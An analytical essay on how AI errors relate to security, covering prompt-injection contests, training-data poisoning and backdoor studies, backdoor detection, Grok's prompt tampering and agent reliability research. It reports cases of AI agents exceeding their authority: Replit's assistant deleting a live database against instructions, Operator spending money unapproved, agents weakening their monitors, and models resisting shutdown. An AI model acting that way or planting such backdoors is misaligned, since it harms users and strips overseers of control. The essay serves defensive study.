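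For each model, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, so persistence kept working, though not equally well in every scenario. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 of the scenarios, but participants succeeded in 13. Uneven effort explains some of the gap, and the rest fits the pattern in CAISI's earlier test, where some targets were far harder than others.

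Individual attacks were also unreliable. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, whereas attacks that had succeeded against weak models seldom worked on strong ones.

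These rates do not predict how often criminals will succeed. The participants could read the whole conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker often would not have. But each attack had to work in a single turn, so participants could not respond to what the agent did. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models to avoid disadvantaging those that lacked it. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest, co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan has since held further rounds, through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

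An attacker provokes these errors deliberately, but they are still ordinary mistakes, because the same weakness can cause errors without an attacker. An assistant that confuses the text it is reading with its owner's instructions might also act on an innocent line in a colleague's email, such as "please forward this to the whole team". CAISI traces hijacking to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and outside data.

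Removing the randomness from a model's answers would stop an attacker who only repeats the same request, but it would help one who has already found an attack that works and make invented package names easier to predict. The developer has to correct the wrong answers, because making them more or less consistent only changes which attackers benefit.

### When is an error exploitable?

An error is exploitable if an outsider can foresee or provoke it, can reach the system, and would gain from the error. He may reach the system directly or through something it relies on, such as a package registry, and his gain may be only the satisfaction of seeing the harm done. A nonexistent package name that a model repeatedly invents usually meets all three conditions. Under the attacker-based definition of security, it is a vulnerability even before anyone registers the name.

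Some package names appeared once in Spracklen's experiment and never again in ten further runs. An attacker could register one of these names as easily as a recurring one, and the malicious package would be just as harmful to anyone who installed it. But the attacker has no reason to expect a model to ever produce the name again, so the first condition is not met.

Attackers cannot publish packages under four of the 104 names that all of Churilov's models invented, because those names belong to a part of npm that the registry reserves for one organisation. An attacker can predict these errors and would profit from them if he could publish there. PyPI's rules have a similar effect. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier list that included more than 100 Python names, they told him that outsiders could register only 41 of them.

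The third condition fails for a museum chatbot that tells everyone the building closes at five when it really closes at six. Anyone can predict and trigger the error, but it's hard to see who would profit from it. Visitors go home early and the museum loses some ticket sales. The museum should correct the mistake, but it would learn little by drawing up a threat model.

Whether an error meets the conditions depends on both the model and how people use it. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that two agents built on the same model can carry radically different risks. An outsider has few ways to attack an agent that only trusted employees can instruct, although a careless employee can still expose it by pasting in text from outside. He has many ways to attack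 an agent that reads customers' emails and the open web, and the damage he can do depends on what the agent has permission to change. Connecting a model to an inbox can therefore make an error exploitable without any change to the model.

This is the strongest practical reason for security teams to study ordinary errors. They cannot tell from an error alone whether it will stay harmless, and an attacker looking for weaknesses will start with the mistakes the model already makes. But the argument applies only to errors that an attacker can predict or trigger. A developer could halve a model's error rate by eliminating one-off slips and leave an attacker with almost as many opportunities as before. A developer could also prevent attackers from exploiting a predictable error, as npm's reserved names do, without making the model any more accurate. And a hospital model that misreads one scan in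 a thousand, for no reason anyone can predict or trigger, may kill a patient without giving an attacker anything to exploit.

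## Are poisoning and tampering security problems, and can they be told apart from ordinary defects?

Nearly everyone classes poisoning and tampering as security problems, because clear cases satisfy both definitions. Somebody causes the failure deliberately, and the change damages integrity, even if integrity is read narrowly to cover only the state of the system. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists data poisoning and intentionally placed backdoors as security risks, and puts the behaviour of uncompromised models in a separate category.

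The case for classifying poisoning and tampering as security problems is weaker when the attacker doesn't break any access rules. The classification also gives little help to an investigator who doesn't know why a model is misbehaving.

### Where an attacker can intervene

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a vast amount of public text, to which anyone who can publish a web page may contribute. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples and human judgements to teach the model to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. Outside contractors often supply this material, and an attacker might infiltrate them. Poisoned examples at this stage can teach a model to comply with unsafe requests in particular contexts, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). The survey adds that well-meant training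 on a specialist subject can also weaken refusals, because it rewards the model for completing tasks but not for staying safe.

Some companies pay another firm to do the training. That firm controls the whole process, including the random numbers from which training starts.

The finished weights are a file, and anyone with permission to write to the storage can edit or replace it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) points out that many organisations download weights from public repositories, where anyone can upload an altered model and claim it is safe. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation, is even easier to alter because it is ordinary text and a change takes effect at once. Every update to the weights, the prompt or the tools gives an attacker another chance to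 get a malicious change past the reviewers.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays roughly constant as models and their training data grow (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to write normally until it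 encountered the phrase and then produce nonsense.

The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-weight model. The researchers judged success by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 marks noticeably worse writing, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an existing model further on data that included examples of obeying harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, and the result depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples.

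Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it straight after pretraining, but it is also conspicuous and easy to teach a model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. Gilmer and colleagues also argued that the side that moves first is at a disadvantage.

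In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these gaps. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made an agent run an attacker's commands, survived the post-training. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

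The researchers allowed 32 tries because a deployed agent may encounter the same trigger many times. By the inequality for repeated attempts, a figure of 92.7% means the average chance on a single try was at least about 8%.

This study also used much more poison than the earlier one. The models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million tokens, well over 200 times what Souly and colleagues used. But the largest model still occasionally issued the command when poison made up 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that a few hundred documents could make a leading commercial model leak data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the same caution about the 250-document result.

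### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI began publishing Grok's prompts and promised to stop employees changing them without review. It also promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

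On xAI's account, nobody had to touch the training data or the weights. The model followed its instructions, and a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong with it. The incident counts as tampering only because the person who changed the prompt lacked authority to do so. Had xAI approved the same words, Grok would have given the same answers, and critics would have complained of bias or poor judgement. (Whether customers should fear a vendor's authorised changes to its own model is a separate legal matter, which a later section takes up.)

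Outsiders have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that the company did not disclose who made it. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). If both explanations are true, people altered a widely used product without permission twice in about three months, which is a serious security weakness whatever their motives. xAI later reversed other prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses. If the company had approved those changes, they were its own mistakes rather than tampering.

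### Poisoning without a break-in

An attacker who poisons pretraining data may never enter anybody's system. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text could reach a training set through comments posted under other people's web pages. To avoid harming live sites, they took pages that a web crawler had already saved, replaced real comments with their own and ran the result through standard cleaning software. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the comments they planted, 71.9% survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. So

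chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try to plant comments on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. But the planted text averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text than the study's documents.

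Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and the models came to prefer that company. Post-training removed more of this preference in larger models than in smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor. The effect of size may depend on what the attacker wants the model to learn, since Graf and colleagues planted a mild opinion and Hu and colleagues planted a precise rule tied to a trigger.

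It is hard to say which of such an attacker's actions is unauthorised. He posts text in a comment box that anyone may use, and the developer's own crawler collects it. The training set is an accurate copy of the web, and nobody altered it after collection. On the narrow reading of integrity, this looks less like a violation than editing a stored file does. Specialists still call it an attack because he supplies the text knowing that a system he has no right to control will learn from it. Someone who plants a prompt injection in an email does much the same.

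This reasoning depends mostly on intent, and intent alone does not distinguish poisoning from publicity. A carmaker that pays people to praise its cars online might shift a model's preferences as the planted comments did, and might intend to. Deception is a better test. Thousands of fake commenters mislead the developer about what people think, and a hidden trigger has few innocent uses. Sincere praise from real customers is not an attack, even though it may bias a model just as much.

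Some artists alter their pictures before posting them, in ways viewers barely notice, so that a model trained on copies will learn false associations. This fits the definition of poisoning, but the artists see themselves as defending their work against a developer that takes it without asking. Each side could write a coherent threat model with the other as the adversary. Methods from computer security can't settle their disagreement about who is entitled to what. The developer's security team has reason to screen for altered images whoever is right, so calling poisoning a security problem does not establish that the poisoner is in the wrong.

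Bad data can also get into a training set by accident. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) analyse training on a mixture in which a share ε of the data is bad:

training loss = (1 − ε) · loss on clean data + ε · loss on bad data

The formula depends on how much bad data there is and what it contains, not on why it is there. Under standard smoothness assumptions, doubling a small ε would roughly quadruple the damage. But in the models the researchers trained, the damage followed a power law whose exponent changed with model size and length of training. In either case, the same text would do the same damage whether it came from a careless supplier or a saboteur.

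That theory concerns overall quality, but an accident can also produce something resembling a backdoor. Suppose one hospital prints a small mark in the corner of its scans, and most of its patients are seriously ill. A model trained on those scans may learn to report illness whenever it sees the mark. It will look accurate in tests on scans without the mark. Microsoft notes in its work on detecting backdoors that "malicious activities or benign failures" could produce such behaviour.

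### Undetectable backdoors

Even an expert with full access to a model may be unable to tell whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for judging loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The firm sells this service to applicants.

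Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

| Pr[T(h̃) = "backdoored"] − Pr[T(h) = "backdoored"] | is negligible

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A slower test might succeed in principle, but it would take too long to be practical.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways to tamper with a model. One uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate for a given message but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden signature check to an existing model. If the least significant digits of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, and so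 practically no chance of finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original. This works for any model, but the guarantee covers only testers who submit inputs and look at the outputs. Someone who examined the model's internals might notice the extra check.

No efficient test can detect the other kind of backdoor, even if the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The trainer plants it by using the agreed algorithm and data and cheating only in the choice of random numbers. The proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, and not the large networks behind chatbots. They also depend on an assumption that most specialists believe but nobody has proved, that no efficient algorithm exists for certain mathematical problems, such as finding a tightly connected group of points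 hidden in a random network.

Both constructions require control over the training or the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result about reconstructing the rule that triggers a backdoor. It covers attackers whose only influence is through labelled examples, which show the model which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour and which should not. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, an investigator with as many examples of the same kind can learn it by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it that way either. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

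However, the proof assumes that the investigator has thousands of examples of the trigger, while someone looking into one strange failure has only one possible example. The proof also concerns learning the rule behind a known backdoor, which is a different task from noticing that a model has one.

### The state of detection in 2026

In February, Microsoft (2026) published research towards a scanner for models whose weights are public. The method has a model generate text freely and relies on memorised pieces of the poisoned training data appearing in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of that premise on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to Harry Potter. The test covered only one backdoor, triggered by a topic, and a fixed trigger phrase might appear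 more often.

In July, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test, which built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers without seeing the training data. Three methods that use a model's internal calculations to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They found other phrases that made the model drop its safeguards. Such phrases also exist for unpoisoned models, so an investigator who discovers one could easily mistake an ordinary weakness for sabotage. A simpler method, trying about 24,000 candidates one by one, did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. They concluded that no method reliably exposes every backdoor.

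Hasan and Hossain found backdoors in five of six models without access to the models' internals, by feeding each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt. About 92% of the alarms were correct, but any one starting prompt exposed a backdoor only 19% of the time. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that examines the weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to the method. Ordinary quality checks cannot replace these methods, because the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored about as well as the clean ones on tests of general ability.

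Even when a search finds a trigger, the result may show that the model learned a hidden association, but not whether somebody planted it. An accidental association, such as the one with the hospital's mark, would look much the same. Explaining how a trigger produces the behaviour is also difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models whose triggers the researchers already knew, and reports that the internal features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour that followed.

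### From a failure to its cause

An investigator who cannot prove the cause can still estimate how likely poisoning is. The following figures are invented. Suppose that 1% of models are poisoned, and that a certain odd failure appears in 50% of poisoned models and 2% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, the numbers would be:

| | Models | Models showing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 50 |
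| Clean | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 248 |

Of the 248 models that show the failure, 50 (about 20%) are poisoned. The failure is 25 times as common in poisoned models as in clean ones, but clean models still account for most of the cases because there are far more of them.

The general rule is

odds of poisoning after the failure = odds before × (rate in poisoned models ÷ rate in clean models)

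The prior odds of poisoning were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 25 gives 25 to 99, or about 20% again. If only 0.1% of models were poisoned, the probability would be about 2%, and if 10% were, it would be about 74%. Nobody knows the true share, so two competent investigators who assume different shares could reach very different conclusions about the same failure.

A failure is stronger evidence of poisoning when clean models rarely show it. None of the clean models that Hu and colleagues tested issued the attacker's command. If such a specific failure appeared in only one clean model in 100,000, with the other figures unchanged, the probability of poisoning would be 99.8%. The command would also point to a server that somebody controls, which would give investigators a lead. A careful attacker would avoid anything so distinctive. If the attacker made a model slightly too generous to certain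 loan applicants, and clean models often made the same error, the ratio would be close to 1 and the failure would be hardly any evidence of poisoning.

### What signatures and records can show

A developer can sign a file of model weights with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature before using the file. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since someone with the key signed it. Checking it would expose a later substitution, but not poisoned data the model had already learned from. A valid signature also cannot show that the signer was honest or that nobody had stolen the key.

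Provenance records log where data came from, and who changed what and when. They can help an investigator find the documents that caused a model's strange behaviour, or the account that edited a prompt. xAI could give the time of the change to Grok almost to the minute, presumably because it had such logs. But a log identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it, and seldom reveals a motive. Even an accurate record of pretraining data would list an attacker's web page among billions of others without marking it as malicious. Records are also only as trustworthy as whoever keeps them, which is a problem when the suspect is the firm that trained the model.

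Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger safeguard, in which the trainer has to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly. The trainer can plant their hidden backdoor just by choosing the random numbers dishonestly, so the proof would have to cover those too. The customer could supply the numbers, or several independent servers could generate them jointly. Producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also suits only a customer who has settled on the method and is renting computing power, not one who relies on the firm's expertise. Even a perfect proof that the trainer used the agreed data would not show that the data was unpoisoned.

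### Does an unknown cause change the classification?

Doubt about what caused one failure does not show that poisoning and accidental defects are the same kind of problem, just as difficulty telling arson from faulty wiring does not make faulty wiring a crime. Under the attacker-based definition, the incident either was a security problem or was not, even though the investigator does not know which. The property-based definition does not require the investigator to establish a motive, but the investigator must still find out whether something wrongly changed the data, weights or instructions, or whether the model learned badly from sound material.

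If an attack is a realistic possibility, an organisation should preserve the weights, logs and training data and limit what the model can do while it investigates, because evidence disappears and an attacker may return. A 20% chance of sabotage justifies these steps for a model that approves loans, but hardly for a museum chatbot that gets the closing time wrong.

Undetectable backdoors matter most before anything has gone wrong. If no inspection can rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted trainer, the buyer has to accept the risk, choose a different trainer or limit what the model can do. Those are security decisions, and the buyer can make them without knowing what caused any particular error.

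## Is unreliable behaviour a security threat when nobody is attacking?

In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. NIST's notice, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, lists three risks of building an agent around a machine-learning model: an attacker may feed the model hostile data, somebody may have planted a backdoor in it, or an uncompromised model may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. The notice describes the third risk as models that "take actions that harm security even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The third risk involves no attacker, so CAISI was using the property-based definition of security, at least for this request.

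The examples in the notice are narrower than its wording. They are models that game their specifications, meeting a goal as written but in a way nobody wanted, and models that otherwise pursue misaligned objectives. Both work towards the wrong thing, which the next section covers. The notice does not mention agents that are merely erratic, and it refers to reliability only as something that poor security can undermine.

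In March, five Princeton researchers told CAISI that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability "even absent adversaries". Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes this claim most explicitly. They argue that an agent can do damage without having a wrong goal if it behaves differently each time it runs. They expected most other replies to focus on attacks and backdoors.

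### The study behind the claim

The filing draws on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over more than 500 runs of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The published version of the study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models, the newest released in May 2026.

The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an imaginary airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

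Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agent's tools fail. They scored the results from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on twelve metrics in four groups. The last column below gives the range of scores across the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard.

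| Dimension | Metrics | Combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Predictability: does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | 0.43 to 0.84 |
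| Safety: how often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm | 0.77 to 1.00 |

If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all the tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completed only 16.7% of its tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, presumably because it failed so regularly. Five runs are also few. An agent that settled every case by tossing a coin would average 0.2 on this measure, although the intended score for a 50–50 split is 0.

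In an earlier version of the study, this formula wrongly gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed. Four readers pointed out the error. Correcting it can only raise scores, so the earlier figures understated how consistent agents were.

The robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Most agents coped well with failing tools. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered accuracy more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96.

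To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely that figure matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks but scored 0.54 on discrimination, the joint lowest, so its stated confidence would hardly help a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score combines both measures by penalising the squared gap between confidence and result.

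The safety score multiplies frequency by severity:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of violations)

A language model judged the violations and their severity, which introduces its own errors. The formula can also give a high score despite rare but severe harm. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of 100, and causes the worst possible harm when it does, scores 0.99 for safety. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of the other three dimensions.

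They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

On τ-bench, the newest models broke compliance rules, such as checking a customer's identity and making no unauthorised changes, much less often than older ones did. Compliance is the dimension closest to security, so the filing's heading that the threats "have not diminished with capability gains" is too sweeping for it. The filing later acknowledges that calibration and safety have improved.

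The results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software. Some agents found GAIA's answers online, and the researchers blocked that route and two others before the final version. More important for CAISI's question, the study deliberately excluded attacks. It can show that agents are erratic, but whether that is a security problem depends on the definition.

### A refund approved three times in five

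The filing's main example is an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. Its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, the lowest score that five runs can produce. The researchers call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces "access controls and policies" inconsistently. They do not say which of the three security properties this inconsistency breaks.

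Confidentiality is unaffected, since nobody sees information they shouldn't. If the customer was entitled to a refund, the two denials were wrong, but the service was running and gave an answer. Counting that as a loss of availability would make every mistaken refusal an outage. If the customer was not entitled to a refund, the three approvals were wrong, but the airline had given the agent permission to issue refunds and its records correctly show what it paid. Integrity is therefore intact on the narrow reading, and this is a security failure only on the broad reading, which includes making correct decisions.

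The published paper uses the same example and warns of damage to the airline's reputation and possible legal liability. It does not call the inconsistency a security problem.

The filing can be read more charitably, because a vulnerability can exist before anyone attacks. Suppose the agent decides each refund request independently, with a 60% chance of approval. Someone with no right to a refund can keep asking, and the chance that at least one of three requests succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The inconsistency is therefore an exploitable error, which makes it a vulnerability even under the attacker-based definition.

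But nobody can exploit the error if the airline allows only one request per booking, or if the agent's only error is sometimes refusing refunds to people who deserve them. So the argument supports a narrower claim than the filing's heading, which is about unreliable behaviour in general.

Rabanser and colleagues also give a better example, in which an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no harm results. But anyone who guessed a reference could get into a stranger's account the same way. The identity check is an ordinary access control, and skipping it exposes customers' private details.

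The filing's real cases support its argument less strongly. New York City's chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question, and a tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Both cases show that bad answers can do harm, but CAISI had asked about agents that make lasting changes outside themselves and had said it was not seeking comments on ordinary chatbots.

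### A database deleted by mistake

In July 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, which makes tools for writing software, deleted a company's live database. According to press reports that Rabanser and colleagues cite, it did so during a freeze on code changes and despite instructions forbidding it. Replit's chief executive apologised.

Under the property-based definition, the deletion was a much clearer security failure than the refund. It removed information the company needed, so it damaged both integrity and availability, even if integrity covers only the state of the system. Under the attacker-based definition, it was a safety failure, as it would have been if an employee had typed the same command by mistake.

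Avižienis and colleagues ask whether an action was "unauthorised". The answer for the deletion depends on whether the agent's authority came from the software or from its instructions. The software allowed the deletion, but the agent had been instructed not to delete the database. An employee who did the same would have exceeded his authority, even if the computer allowed it. The same applies to a smaller incident in the paper, in which OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user to confirm. It leaked and destroyed nothing, but it used his payment details in a way he had not approved.

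Rabanser and colleagues say their metrics could have revealed Replit's problem before release, for example by testing whether the ban on deletion held when someone reworded the instructions. Such testing would catch a frequent failure but could easily miss a rare one. If an agent deleted something important in one task out of 1,000, running 26 tasks five times each would have only about a 12% chance of revealing the failure.

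Accidents can also harm people who have never used the agent. In 2026, models under test at Anthropic reached outside systems. The company had told the models they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. Because no person intended to harm the owners of those systems, a strict attacker-based definition would imply that they suffered no security failure, even though software they had not let in was acting on their machines.

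### Is this just safety engineering?

The Princeton researchers took their methods from aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial control. They told CAISI that these fields treat internal failures that involve no adversary as "first-class security concerns", but the fields usually call them safety concerns. Two of the standards cited in the published paper, for industrial electronics and for road vehicles, have "functional safety" in their titles, and the paper describes the whole tradition as safety-critical engineering.

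The choice of word matters because safety engineers normally set targets as probabilities. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Such a target describes average performance, but an attacker looks for the worst case. A buyer who treated a reliability score of 0.87, the highest on the dashboard, as a measure of security would still not know how the agent responds to planted instructions.

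Proving high reliability is difficult even without attackers. The filing suggests that agents running critical infrastructure on their own will probably need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and adds that no current agent comes close. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent failed less than once in 1,000 tasks, and about 300,000 for less than once in 100,000. In the Princeton study, one agent's basic test consisted of 955 attempts, five at each of 191 tasks.

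The filing argues that existing cybersecurity frameworks deal with adversaries and do not fully cover these failures. If so, one remedy is to add reliability to those frameworks, and another is to leave them alone and apply safety standards to agents. The filing recommends the first but gives little reason to prefer it. The best support it offers is the controls that security teams already run.

### Controls that work whatever the cause

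Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete it, even if a prompt injection, a poisoned model or a mistake leads it to try.

The earlier formulas for accidents and attacks show why this works. Let L(x) now be the cost, in money, of the agent's response to input x, and suppose its permissions make it impossible to lose more than c on any one task. Then

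Σ p(x) · L(x) ≤ c and max L(x) ≤ c

The limit c caps both the average loss from accidents and the worst loss an attacker can cause. If an airline's payment software blocks any refund above $500 and stops after 20 refunds a day, the agent can't pay out more than $10,000 a day, whether the cause is an accident or an attack.

The limit has to be enforced somewhere the model cannot override it. Telling an agent never to refund more than $500 relies on the agent to obey, and Replit's assistant disobeyed its instruction. But an agent with very little access may not be able to do its job.

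Rollback, the ability to undo changes, also helps in both cases. The Princeton researchers think it is especially important for agents that work without supervision. A programmer can reject a change that a coding assistant proposes, but nobody reviews an unsupervised agent's decisions before they take effect. Rollback is less dependable against an attacker, who may target the backups first. It also restores only integrity and availability, not confidentiality, because undoing changes can't make a leaked medical record private again.

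Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, but only if the agent cannot alter them. The TechRadar article recommends relying on records kept by the system the agent acts on, because agents have weakened their own monitors. It mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. The author's company sells security services, but the advice is sound whether the agent misbehaves by accident or on purpose.

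Other precautions work for only one kind of failure. Screening emails for planted instructions doesn't stop an agent from misreading an ordinary email. Retrying a tool that has timed out helps with a bad connection but not with forged results. An organisation that completely merged its security and reliability work would probably neglect one of them.

Security staff have a practical reason to care about unreliable agents, because some of the same controls guard against both attacks and unreliable behaviour. These staff usually decide what a program may access, and they have to decide before anyone knows why it will go wrong. But sharing controls doesn't settle whether unreliable behaviour should be called a security threat. Backups protect a company from both attacks and floods, and people who define security in terms of attackers do not call a flood a security breach.

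### What others told CAISI

In May, CAISI staff summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, which are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. This fits the case for shared controls, but it does not amount to agreement that unreliability is itself a security threat.

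The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, cited research on models that resist being shut down. Such resistance is closer to CAISI's own examples of misaligned objectives than to Princeton's erratic refund agent. The Information Technology Industry Council had already taken a broader view. In November 2025, it warned that highly capable models can fail unpredictably at basic tasks and set off a chain of errors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. It discussed such failures alongside other risks of agents, including prompt injection and data poisoning.

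If "security" includes every kind of unreliability, any security rules will apply to far more of what developers do, which has commercial consequences. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) treats the effect of security rules on the economics of AI as a key question.

### The October guidance

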